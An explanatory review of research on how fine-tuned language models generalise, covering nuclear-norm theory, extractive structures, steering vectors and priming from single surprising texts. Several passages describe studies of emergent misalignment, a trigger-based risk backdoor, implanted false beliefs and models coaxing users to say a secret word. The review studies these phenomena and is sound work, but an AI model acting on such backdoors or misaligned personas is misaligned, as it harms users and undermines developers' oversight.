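Here x stands for the unseen statement that Raul speaks French. The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²). For a matrix of this size, the nuclear norm is the square root of the squared Frobenius norm plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. The determinant is x − 1, so the nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

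| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, where the table contains nothing about Raul's French, while the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where Raul's row is a copy of Alice's. Keeping the nuclear norm small therefore fills in the missing entry to match Alice's row.

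Suppose that three people live in Paris with no stated language, and all three have the row (1, x). The nuclear norm becomes √(5 + 3x² + 2√3|1 − x|), which is smallest at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58. Setting x to 1 would still make all the rows identical, but it would add a large entry to three rows instead of one, so the minimum lies between 0 and 1. With m_train rows like Alice's and m_test rows like Raul's, the best value of x is √(m_train/m_test), or 1 if there are more training subjects than test subjects. The proof by Huang and colleagues centres on the same calculation, carried out for any number of cities.

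### Where gradient descent leads

Both norms come from gradient descent, which lowers the training penalty through repeated small adjustments, rather than from the penalty itself. Once a model gets every training statement right, the penalty is small but never zero, and it can always fall further if all the weights grow. Training therefore enlarges the weights indefinitely, and only their proportions can settle.

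Theorem 1 describes these proportions. It uses the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. A positive margin over every wrong answer means the model's first choice is correct, and a margin of zero is a tie. Among all tables in which every training statement has a margin of at least 1, gradient descent in the merged form leads to the proportions of the table with the smallest Frobenius norm. In the separate form, it leads towards a table with a small nuclear norm. Researchers call this kind of tendency an implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure, not from the training goal.

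The nuclear norm appears because the separate form stores each number as a product of two factors. In both forms, half the sum of the squares of the trained weights ends up small. Storing the number 9 as a single weight makes this quantity 81/2, or 40.5. Storing it as 3 × 3 makes it (9 + 9)/2, or 9. In general, a number w contributes w²/2 when merged and only |w| when separate. The same is true of each singular value, so the total for a separate table is the sum of its singular values, which is the nuclear norm.

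Penalizing the sum of the singular values instead of the sum of their squares favors tables with few patterns. Singular values of 2 and 0 have the same sum of squares as two values of about 1.41, but they add up to 2 instead of 2.83. In the example with Alice and Raul, the singular values are 2 and 0 when x = 1, and about 1.62 and 0.62 when x = 0.

### The margin on unseen implications

Theorem 2 applies this to the missing statements. In the separate form, every unseen implication has a margin of at least

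min(√(m_train/m_test), 1)

In the merged form, the margin between the correct language and any other language is exactly 0. The table gives the bound for several numbers of subjects per pair.

| Training subjects | Test subjects | Bound, separate form | Margin over other languages, merged form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 0.50 | 0 |
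| 4 | 396 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.10 | 0 |

The row with one training subject and three test subjects matches the experiment with 20 pairs, and the row with four and 16 matches the fine-tuning tests on real language models. The bound depends on the ratio of training to test subjects, not on their number, so four training subjects give the same bound as 400 if the number of test subjects grows in proportion. Adding people whose language is never mentioned lowers the bound, even though the evidence about the others has not changed.

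The bound is above zero whenever there is at least one training subject per pair. Huang and colleagues say this explains why a few examples were enough for real language models. The theorem is consistent with that finding, but it gives the same bound of 0.50 for all five of their associations, and the fine-tuned models did far better on some than on others. They also did not vary the ratio in a real language model while holding everything else fixed, so the square-root formula is still untested there.

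The margin of 0.10 is relative to a training margin of 1, and both grow as training continues. Suppose that the proportions have settled and the training margins have reached 10, so that even the most probable wrong answers are about 22,000 times less probable than the correct one. With five pairs and four training subjects to 16 test subjects, the correct language in an unseen implication then has a margin of 5 over the other languages and a probability of about 97%. With one training subject to 99 test subjects, the correct language still ranks first, but its margin is 1 and its probability is about 39%.

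More training would raise the 39%, but slowly. The adjustments shrink along with the penalty, so with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, each unit of margin takes more than twice as long to gain as the one before. A low ratio could therefore affect the result of any training run of realistic length.

The first two theorems hold the attention weights fixed. For the merged form, Huang and colleagues also prove Theorem 3, which lets the attention weights change. If all the entries of the table start out equal and the attention weights do too, the loss on the missing implications never falls below the natural logarithm of the number of languages during training. With 20 languages this is about 3.0, the loss from giving each language a probability of 5%. Stopping training too early therefore cannot explain why the merged form fails.

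It does so because the languages have symmetrical roles in the training data. Swapping French with German in Raul's column, and making the matching swaps among the training subjects, leaves the training problem unchanged. A merged model that starts out symmetrical therefore stays symmetrical and never separates the two languages for Raul.

### Why the theory cannot tell French from Java

The proof does not depend on what the tokens stand for. If programming languages replace the spoken ones, the training set is still the same list of symbols. Gradient descent then produces the same table with the same margins, so the model predicts that Raul programs in Java as strongly as it predicted that he speaks French. Any other method that used only these symbols would have the same problem, because the data do not show that a city usually influences which language people speak but has little to do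 with which programming language they use.

The evidence for the spurious link may even look good by ordinary standards. If people chose at random among five programming languages, four people from Paris would all choose the same one only once in 125 times, so a statistician who knew nothing about cities or computers could reasonably suspect a connection.

But the one-layer model generalises because of how it stores the table, and its generalising has little to do with how strongly the data support the link. With a single training subject per pair, the data contain no repeated coincidence, since one programmer in Paris has to use some language. The bound is still positive, and with one test subject per pair it is as high as it can be.

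Only earlier knowledge could separate the two cases. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses such knowledge to define a spurious link. It considers a fine-tuning set in which a trait, such as a persona, appears throughout alongside the task the developer wants to teach. The link between trait and task is spurious if it would be surprising given the pretraining data, in which the two are independent. By this standard, the link from Paris to Java is spurious, unlike the link from Paris to French.

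However, a surprising link can be true. A developer who teaches a model that residents of a made-up town speak a made-up language wants the model to apply this to new residents, although nothing in pretraining supports the link. Comparing a link with earlier knowledge can show that it is unexpected, but someone still has to decide whether it is wrong.

The symbolic task also has no exceptions, because everyone with the same fact has the same implication. In real data, a spurious link would usually have exceptions, such as a programmer in Paris who uses Python. Theorem 2 gives no margin for such data, so it is unclear how many exceptions would stop the model from generalising.

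### Assumptions behind the positive result

The proof that the separate form generalises has a gap. For this form, Theorem 1 shows only that gradient descent approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement. Theorem 2 describes the table with the smallest nuclear norm, and the stationary point might not be that table. Earlier work ruled out this mismatch for problems with two possible answers, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that it can also be ruled out for problems with more. The proof for the merged form doesn't have this gap, because every stationary point there is the true minimum. Theorem 2 also needs a technical condition to exclude certain unusual solutions.

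The theorem assumes vectors at least as long as the number of independent patterns in the final table, but in practice the separate form generalised with shorter ones. In one test, Huang and colleagues made three-quarters of the subjects training subjects, for which the formula gives a table with 20 independent patterns. The model still learned the missing implications with vectors of only four numbers. The proof does not cover this case, but the result suggests that a model does not need much spare capacity to generalise this way.

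There are larger differences between the one-layer model and a real language model:

- The model has one layer of linear attention, without the further layers and non-linear steps of a real transformer.
- The tokens have no built-in similarities, so Paris is no closer to Berlin than to a programming language.
- Every pair has the same number of training subjects and the same number of test subjects.
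- Training starts from nothing, with no pretraining.
- The positive result assumes fixed attention weights. Huang and colleagues left the case with trainable attention to future work.

The theorem also describes the limit of endless training, without specifying how many steps it takes to get near it. The one-layer models trained for 20,000 steps, but the real language models generalised after at most 100. The language models also used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that scales the adjustment to each weight separately, while Theorem 1 covers only plain gradient descent. Nuclear norms may still partly explain why large models generalise from so little, but the theorem does not prove it.

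*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) avoids some of these simplifications. It analyses attention and a non-linear layer as they train together, first in pretraining and then in both full and low-rank fine-tuning. The low-rank case matters here because an adapter is also a product of two matrices that training adjusts separately. The earlier argument about such products might therefore apply to the change an adapter makes, even in a layer whose original weights are a single matrix.

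In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the model also learns the vectors for its tokens. Each subject's vector holds the facts about that subject, and a small non-linear network selects the fact needed to answer the question. But the theory deals with random facts, which have no pattern to extend to new subjects, so it doesn't cover what a model might infer beyond the facts it was taught.

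### The reversal curse in the same model

Separate matrices are not enough for every kind of inference. Ma and colleagues used Theorem 1 to study the reversal curse in almost the same one-layer model. They proved that a model trained only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob" gives the same score to every possible wife of Bob, even with separate matrices.

The table with the open entry x helps to show why. This time, the columns are the person in the question and the rows are the answer:

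| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Bob | 1 (her husband) | 1 (his own name) |
| Answer: Alice | 1 (her own name) | x (his wife) |

The statement about the husband fixes only the top left entry. If the other three are free, the nuclear norm is smallest when all of them are zero, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. Adding the sentences "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" fixes two more entries, leaving only x free. This gives the same matrix as before, whose nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1.

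This is a simplification for a single couple. Ma and colleagues prove that for any larger number of couples, the correct wife scores higher than every other answer, assuming the norm problem has only one solution. Minimizing the nuclear norm can therefore fill a gap only if the surrounding entries already form a pattern to copy. The training subjects provide that pattern for Raul, and the statements about names provide it here.

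### Geometry without an obvious saving

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) challenge explanations of this type in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They distinguish two ways a model could store facts. An associative memory is a lookup table of the pairs that occurred together in training. In a geometric memory, the vectors reflect how closely things are related, including things that never occurred together. Raul and French in the separate form are a simple example of geometric memory.

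The main test used a large network of points in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. A model memorised every link between neighbouring points and also learned the full paths to some of the endpoints. It then had to produce the full paths to other endpoints. If the model stored the links as a lookup table, it would have to learn to chain together every link along a path before it could give even the first step, and this should become exponentially harder to learn as the path gets longer. Yet transformers succeeded on very large networks, and so did Mamba, a different type of model. The results were reliable on large networks only when training included the links in both directions, which is another sign of the reversal curse.

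These results support the idea that a model can learn to relate things that no training example connects. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the usual pressures from a model's design, training goal or training procedure do not explain why this happens. They found geometric memory even when the number of independent patterns was not limited, and even when this kind of memory was no more compact than a lookup table.

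The two sets of findings are compatible. In the symbolic task, copying Alice's pattern lowers the nuclear norm, so the separate form favours it. Where the norm can't be lowered this way, something else must produce the geometry. In a much simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to ordinary training on prediction error, which strengthens some directions more than others. They leave the explanation for deeper models open, and note that the evidence for this sort of reasoning over memorised links has so far come from symbolic tasks.

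## What is found inside fine-tuned models

The one-layer model starts training with no knowledge, but a real language model starts fine-tuning with what it learned in pretraining. Several groups have therefore looked inside fine-tuned models for signs that fine-tuning reuses structure from pretraining. If it does, a few examples may be enough because they only have to connect something new to what the model can already do. The evidence for this idea is good in some cases and weak in others.

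While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the list has 5,120 numbers. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. A direction is a fixed pattern across the list, and researchers can add or remove one while the model runs, without changing any weights.

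### Storing a fact and using it

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught the model OLMo-7B where 20 invented people live, using one sentence per person ("John Doe lives in Tokyo") and eight passes through the data. They then gave the model the words "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" and ranked 20 languages by the probability it assigned to each. The correct language ranked first for all 20 people. The fine-tuning data did not mention languages, so the model must have learned the link from Tokyo to Japanese in pretraining.

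Their explanation, which they call an extractive structure, has three kinds of component:

- Informative components store the new fact. Fine-tuning changes their weights so that "John Doe" leads to "Tokyo".
- Upstream components process the prompt and pass a representation of John Doe to the informative components.
- Downstream components receive "Tokyo" and turn it into "Japanese".

Only the informative components need to change. Researchers can find them by putting a single component's fine-tuned weights into the original model and checking whether the right answer becomes more probable. A downstream component keeps its original weights but should help once it receives its input from the fine-tuned model. Blanking out an upstream component should do more damage when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights. Feng and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients instead of making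 every swap. The new addresses appeared mainly in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name, and the step from address to language took place in late layers at the end of the prompt.

They checked this by freezing some of the 32 layers during fine-tuning. They also tested facts that come second in the chain. For example, the model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple. The table shows the mean rank of the right answer, where 0 is best and random order would give 9.5.

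| Frozen layers | New fact comes first (language) | New fact comes second (mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the trained facts perfectly unless all the layers were frozen. Two models can therefore repeat a new fact equally well but differ completely in what they conclude from it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes a similar division between one route that adds the new information at the name and another that recalls it at the last token before the answer. Some facts needed both routes, while for others one was enough.

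The models in Balesni and colleagues' study could not combine two new facts that came from separate documents. This is puzzling given the layer results, because if ordinary fine-tuning stores every fact in both early and late layers, a model should be able to combine one new fact from the early layers with another from the late layers. So two-hop reasoning must require more than reusable components.

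### Facts before implications

Feng and colleagues also propose an explanation for how downstream components arise. Suppose a model already knows where John Doe lives and then reads a sentence about which language people in his city speak. It can memorise the sentence or learn to derive the language from the stored address. Only a model that already knows the address can learn to do the latter, so the order of the training data should matter.

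They tested this with invented relations, assigning a random animal to each of 20 cities. For each of 80 people, they trained the model on both a fact ("John Doe dax Tokyo") and its implication ("John Doe wug the tiger"). This gave an average of four people per city, the number Huang and colleagues later used. They then trained the model on only the facts for 20 new people. It inferred the new people's animals far better when the earlier training had put facts before implications, or mixed them, than when all the implications had come first, though it learned the training sentences in every case. The one-layer theorem does not capture this effect of order, because it assumes that each adjustment uses the whole training set.

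In a second test, they moved the learned step into another model. They taught the model the facts, then the implications, and recorded how the weights changed in the second stage. They then taught a fresh copy different cities for the same 80 people and added the recorded change to its weights. Everyone would keep their old animal if the change only linked names to animals, but would get the animal of their new city if it linked cities to animals.

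The transfer raised the new city's animal from a mean rank of 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, the transferred change came from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, and the mean rank was 8.38. The old animals also rose, to a mean rank of 3.30, so the change included some memorised pairs.

This is strong evidence that models can learn a reusable step from a few people per city, but weaker evidence about pretraining, which the experiments only imitated through fine-tuning. The results depended on the learning rate and were less clear in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. Even the model trained on the implications before the facts inferred a few animals. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a second, unidentified mechanism.

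Knowledge that does come from pretraining varies in how well it supports new learning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random animal. A model might be trained to pair Paris with "crab", with no mention of continents, and then have to choose an animal for Munich. The training data included at least four subjects per animal.

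Before fine-tuning, researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the continent from the model's activations for a place name. Across 70 relations, this accuracy correlated with success on new subjects, with a coefficient between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for four other properties, including how well the model recalled the original answers.

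Researchers can use a correlation like this to predict which relations will generalise, but it cannot show that linear readability causes the generalisation. Some relations may appear in more varied ways in pretraining text, which could make them both easier to read out and easier for the model to draw conclusions from. To test whether readability is the cause, researchers would have to change how readable a relation is and see whether generalisation changes too. Shi came close to such a test by adding a training penalty that changed how a model stored new facts and improved its two-hop answers, though on a different task.

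### An adapter that adds one vector

Extractive structures handle facts that differ from person to person. Other cases of out-of-context reasoning may be simpler, because all the training examples support the same conclusion. For example, a model trained to always take the risky option can later describe itself as a risk-taker. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that in such cases a low-rank adapter often does little more than add one constant vector to the activations.

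A rank-one adapter can push activations along only one line, so finding a single direction in it is partly guaranteed by construction. Its matrix A is a single row and B is a single column, so BAx is always the column B multiplied by a number that depends on the input x. Wang and colleagues used rank 64, which allows 64 independent directions, so finding a single direction there is more informative.

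The researchers put the adapter in one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. They compared the 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly every pair scored close to 1 or −1, so the adapter added vectors along nearly the same line on both texts, though their length and sign could vary from token to token.

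The researchers then replaced the adapter with a fixed vector, either extracted from the adapter or trained from scratch. The tasks differed in how well this worked:

- **Risky or safe choices.** This was the clearest success. A vector did as well as the adapter, and many of the words closest to the "safe" vector had to do with caution or reduction.
- **Hidden functions.** A model had to describe a mathematical function that it knew only by a code name. Trained vectors worked, while vectors extracted from the adapter were less reliable.
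- **Hidden cities.** The results were weaker. For Tokyo, adapters and vectors had some success in only a few middle layers, and the words closest to the vector extracted from the adapter made no sense.
- **A risk backdoor.** The model learned to take risks only when a trigger was present, but neither an adapter nor a vector led it to report that it had a backdoor. Since both failed, the task cannot show whether a vector is enough for this kind of inference.

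For the functions and cities, the researchers added the trained vectors only at the code name, so each vector is constant for one name but not for every prompt. This limits the account because a vector added everywhere cannot make Raul speak French and another person in the training data speak German.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to models that write insecure code or try to make a user say a secret word, and tests whether the models can describe these habits. Models with a rank-one adapter in a single layer described the insecure code accurately 85% of the time, compared with 82% for a much larger adapter and 87% for a directly trained vector. On the word game, the larger adapter did somewhat better. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code were close to perpendicular, and neither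 worked well on the other's task.

### Few examples, unrelated prompts

A constant vector in the Qwen model has only 5,120 numbers to learn, compared with the model's 14 billion weights. If the training examples share a theme, they also push the vector in similar directions, so the common part of their adjustments adds up while the details of individual examples partly cancel out. The later layers can already respond to directions that stand for familiar concepts, so training does not have to build that response. The nuclear-norm argument is another reason to expect simple changes, but these studies did not test whether it explains the adapters.

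Wang and colleagues did not measure how few examples are needed to train a vector, but they cite work by Dunefsky and Cohan in which one was enough. Their explanation that training finds a representation the model already has is less certain, because repeated runs on the same function produced vectors with low similarity to one another and to the vector obtained by comparing the code name with the real function. Several different vectors may have the same effect, or training may find directions that work but do not match any one existing concept.

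The vector affects unrelated prompts because it does not depend on the prompt. If all the fine-tuning examples are about baking, a push towards baking lowers the penalty on all of them, and there are no other examples on which it would raise the penalty. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such pushes in 33 fine-tuned models. They averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. When they added this average to the activations of a model that had learned false facts about cakes, its reply to a request for a joke turned into baking instructions.

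They also tested the push's effect by resetting the activations along that direction to their original values. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, but not Gemma, whose activations had changed so much that any such reset tended to do harm. These results support the idea that the push is a form of overfitting to the shared theme.

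Mixing in other text should then weaken the constant push, and adding just one ordinary web page for every ten synthetic documents did greatly reduce the traces. In the Llama model, however, this also weakened the implanted belief. Using fewer fine-tuning documents reduced the traces too, so the push seems to come from the narrowness of the data, not its small size.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

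Emergent misalignment is a natural place to look for a shared direction, since training a model on one kind of bad answer changes its answers on many other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (July 2026) tested whether the relevant structure exists before this training. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be a helpful assistant.

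Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious. Since only the description changed, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf used these differences to find a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code). The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Most of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

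Nadaf fixed this subspace before fine-tuning any model to misbehave, then intervened on it in two ways. A second language model judged each answer, counting it as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% | – |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
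| Subspace added to the original model, highest dose with coherent answers | 45.4% | No misalignment |

Together, these interventions support the claim that the subspace causes misalignment. Adding it produces misalignment without bad training data, and removing it during this kind of training prevents misalignment from developing. Random directions had no such effect, so the result does not come from disturbing the activations in general. The subspace's overlap with the direction for the model's usual assistant character does not explain the result either, since removing only the part outside that direction also gave 0.0% misalignment.

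But it is unclear exactly what Nadaf removed. The fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. The projection may therefore have removed the ability to play any bad character. The random subspace used for comparison was also probably a less important part of the activations to begin with. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so a trained model may have other ways to express it. When weight changes along the same directions were blocked, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block.

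Nadaf also tested whether the same amount of bad data does more harm when it covers more domains. The total was always 230,447 tokens. The main measure was how much training raised the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers. The increase was 128.2 when one model was trained on all four domains together, 115.6 when four adapters, each trained on one domain's share, were added up, and 115.2 when the training data was harmless text from four domains.

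The difference of about 13 is statistically reliable but small, and most of the increase occurs even with harmless data. The difference also depends on the measure. When Nadaf subtracted the change in the log-probability of good answers, the joint training scored 9.2 below the combined adapters, although still 6.3 above the harmless mixture. Answers were judged misaligned 26.9% of the time after training on four domains and 15.4% on average after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data across domains makes it more harmful, but a safer conclusion is that spreading it gave no clear protection.

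### Where the accounts disagree

The persona study used a model that had already been through assistant training, so it does not show whether pretraining created the subspace. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied earlier versions of a different model, OLMo-3-7B. They could extract directions for traits such as "evil" after 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these to the finished assistant still changed its behaviour. The early directions were only loosely similar to the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that could steer the original model towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activated this feature most strongly quoted morally questionable characters.

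These results make it plausible that such a direction comes from pretraining, but fine-tuning does not always use it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time when trained with a low-rank adapter, and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning on the same data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, and steering the model away from the persona direction during training raised the misalignment rate from about 19% to 28%.

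The apparent conflict with Nadaf's 0.0% may come from the difference in method. Nadaf removed whatever lay along the chosen directions, while Drake and Eberstadt kept pushing the activations the opposite way, and training may have compensated for that push. Still, a developer cannot assume that opposing a "bad" direction during training makes a model safer.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is a general misalignment direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. They could also predict where misalignment would appear from the original model's activations. The further a prompt's activations were from those of the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with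 an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the best layer for each combination and averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, so individual answers are harder to predict.

This is also a correlation, and it is compatible with the model adopting a persona more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. But it is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning flips a switch that makes the whole model bad, and models that Li and colleagues only told to be evil did not show the same pattern. The four domains Nadaf studied shared a subspace before fine-tuning, whereas the directions in these trained models often differed when one dataset was code and the other was advice. Both findings can be true if fine-tuning uses the shared structure in some cases and works differently in others.

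In all of these studies, what a model already represents affects how far new training spreads, but the results do not establish a single mechanism. The most direct evidence that training reuses existing representations comes from weight transfer between models for facts and from the persona interventions for broad behaviour, though both rely mainly on one model. The persona experiments help explain how training on a narrow topic can have wide effects, but they used thousands of bad examples, so they do not show that a handful would be enough.

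## Training on a single surprising text

Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind used far less data, training models on one odd text at a time. After learning a single made-up claim about a colour, a model began to name that colour in answers unrelated to the claim.

### The Outlandish texts

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts. The last sentence of each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), three places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), three jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) or three foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories. The categories range from plain facts to words in random order, with dull stories, fantastical tales and false encyclopedia entries in between. Each keyword therefore appears both where a reader might expect it and where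 it makes no sense.

The researchers used a separate training run for each Outlandish text. Partway through ordinary training on either Wikipedia or Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the text. They did this for 20 batches in a row with Alpaca and 40 with Wikipedia. Over the 20 Alpaca batches, the model trained on the text 20 times and on 140 ordinary examples.

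One of the texts contains strange claims about hurricanes and ends by linking the feeling of joy with vermilion, a bright red-orange. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also gave vermilion as a possible colour for sand and human skin.

### Scoring priming and memorisation

Two scores compare the keyword's probability after training with its probability before. The memorisation score uses the training text itself, up to the keyword:

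memorisation score = P_after(keyword | training text) / P_before(keyword | training text)

The priming score uses other prompts on the same theme, such as the start of a sentence about the colour of sand, and averages the ratios:

priming score = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

In both cases, a score of 1 means no change. Here is a priming score for "vermilion" with invented probabilities:

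| Test prompt | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of sand is | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 200 |
| The colour of polluted water is | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 500 |
| The colour of human skin is | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 20 |

The priming score is (200 + 500 + 20) / 3 = 240. But the model would say "vermilion" at most 1% of the time, because the word was so improbable to begin with. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model uses the word often. Sun and colleagues also had models generate text, and found that the keyword appeared more often as its probability rose.

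### A prediction made before training

Sun and colleagues tested how well eight measures taken before training predicted priming afterwards, including the text's length, its readability and the model's average error on it. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in context. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held for two sizes of Google's PaLM-2, an instruction-trained version of PaLM-2, and the small open models Gemma-2b and Llama-7b.

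All 110 texts with the same keyword share the same test prompts, so their priming scores use the same "before" probabilities. Differences in priming between those texts can therefore come only from what the model learned, and the formula alone cannot produce this result. The memorisation score, however, divides by the same probability that is used as the predictor, so a surprising keyword can reach a much higher score.

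Priming was much weaker when the prompt and the text had different themes. A text about a colour had only a small effect on prompts about countries or jobs. When the researchers trained on two texts with different themes at once, each caused about as much priming as it did alone.

They also varied the spacing from one presentation per batch to one every 50 batches, and surprising keywords still caused more priming than unsurprising ones. With one presentation every 20 batches, the pattern was visible after three presentations.

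Surprise mattered much less when the text was only in the prompt. Sun and colleagues gave a PaLM-2 model each text along with a statement that the story was true and had "numerous strange consequences", followed by the usual test prompts. Although this wording encourages odd answers, the keyword's initial probability predicted priming only weakly, and more clearly for some keywords, such as "electrician", than for others. Stray material in a prompt can still affect newer models. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026), which used a different test design, reports that numbers placed in the prompt changed which people Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed for a dinner party. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such effect.

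### Leakage without a rule

A natural explanation for the pattern is that learning a surprising word requires a larger change to the model, and part of that change affects other prompts. The one-layer model from the earlier proof, which adds an entry for the subject to an entry for the relation, illustrates this. If the only training statement about vermilion is that it is the colour of joy, training raises two entries for vermilion equally, one for joy and one for colour. The higher colour entry then makes vermilion a more likely answer to every question about a colour, including the colour of polluted water.

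Suppose that training changes only these two entries and stops when vermilion has a probability of 50% in the training statement. If its probability started at 1 in 100,000, its odds relative to all other answers rise about 100,000-fold. Half of the rise in its score comes from the colour entry, so its odds on every other colour question rise by the square root of 100,000, or about 316 times. If its probability started at 1 in 10, its odds rise ninefold in the training statement and only triple on other colour questions.

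Priming happens even in the merged form of the model, which cannot infer which language Raul speaks. It therefore differs from the inferences in the earlier experiments. Even the false conclusion about Java followed a learned link from Raul's city, but nothing connects polluted water with joy. The training text and the test prompt both concern a colour, and that is enough for the word to carry over from the text to the prompt.

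The explanation also predicts that priming should increase with memorisation. Sun and colleagues checked this over the first five training steps. In PaLM-2, texts with larger gains in memorisation tended to have larger gains in priming, but in Llama and Gemma they did not. PaLM-2 also differed significantly from its instruction-trained version, which has the same architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the differences between models. Sun and colleagues say that the mechanism is still unknown. A larger change may well partly explain the priming in PaLM-2, but in the other models something else must determine how much the change affects unrelated contexts.

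### Spreading out the surprise

The first of two remedies, the stepping-stone method, uses a language model to rewrite the text so that an explanation and a closely related word come before the keyword. For example, one Outlandish text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first says that the banana is bright red-orange instead of its usual yellow, and then names the colour as vermilion. This makes the keyword much less surprising, because some of the surprise now falls on the earlier words.

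Sun and colleagues tried this on the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Two other kinds of rewriting, one that only reworded and rearranged the text and one that spelled out its consequences, reduced priming less. The comparison with these other rewritings matters because the researchers had picked the texts with the highest scores, which might have fallen somewhat on any second attempt.

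They regard the result as strong evidence that a keyword's low probability causes priming. It is good evidence, but the rewriting changes more than the keyword's probability. In the original, "vermilion" follows a phrase about the colour of a banana, which is much like the test prompts about the colour of sand. In the new version, it follows a phrase about describing a red-orange more accurately, which is less like those prompts. The model may be less likely to produce "vermilion" on the test prompts partly because it has learned to produce the word after a more specific cue.

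The score also counts only the exact keyword. If a model trained on the rewritten text started describing polluted water as red-orange, the priming score would not count it. Sun and colleagues suggest that future versions of the score could include synonyms and related words.

### Discarding the largest weight changes

The second remedy leaves the text unchanged and adjusts the weights after training. The researchers compare each weight with its value before the model trained on the text, restore the 8% that changed most to their old values, and keep all the other changes.

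| Remedy | PaLM-2 | Gemma-2b | Llama-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Discarding the largest 8% of changes | 96% | 70% | 50% |

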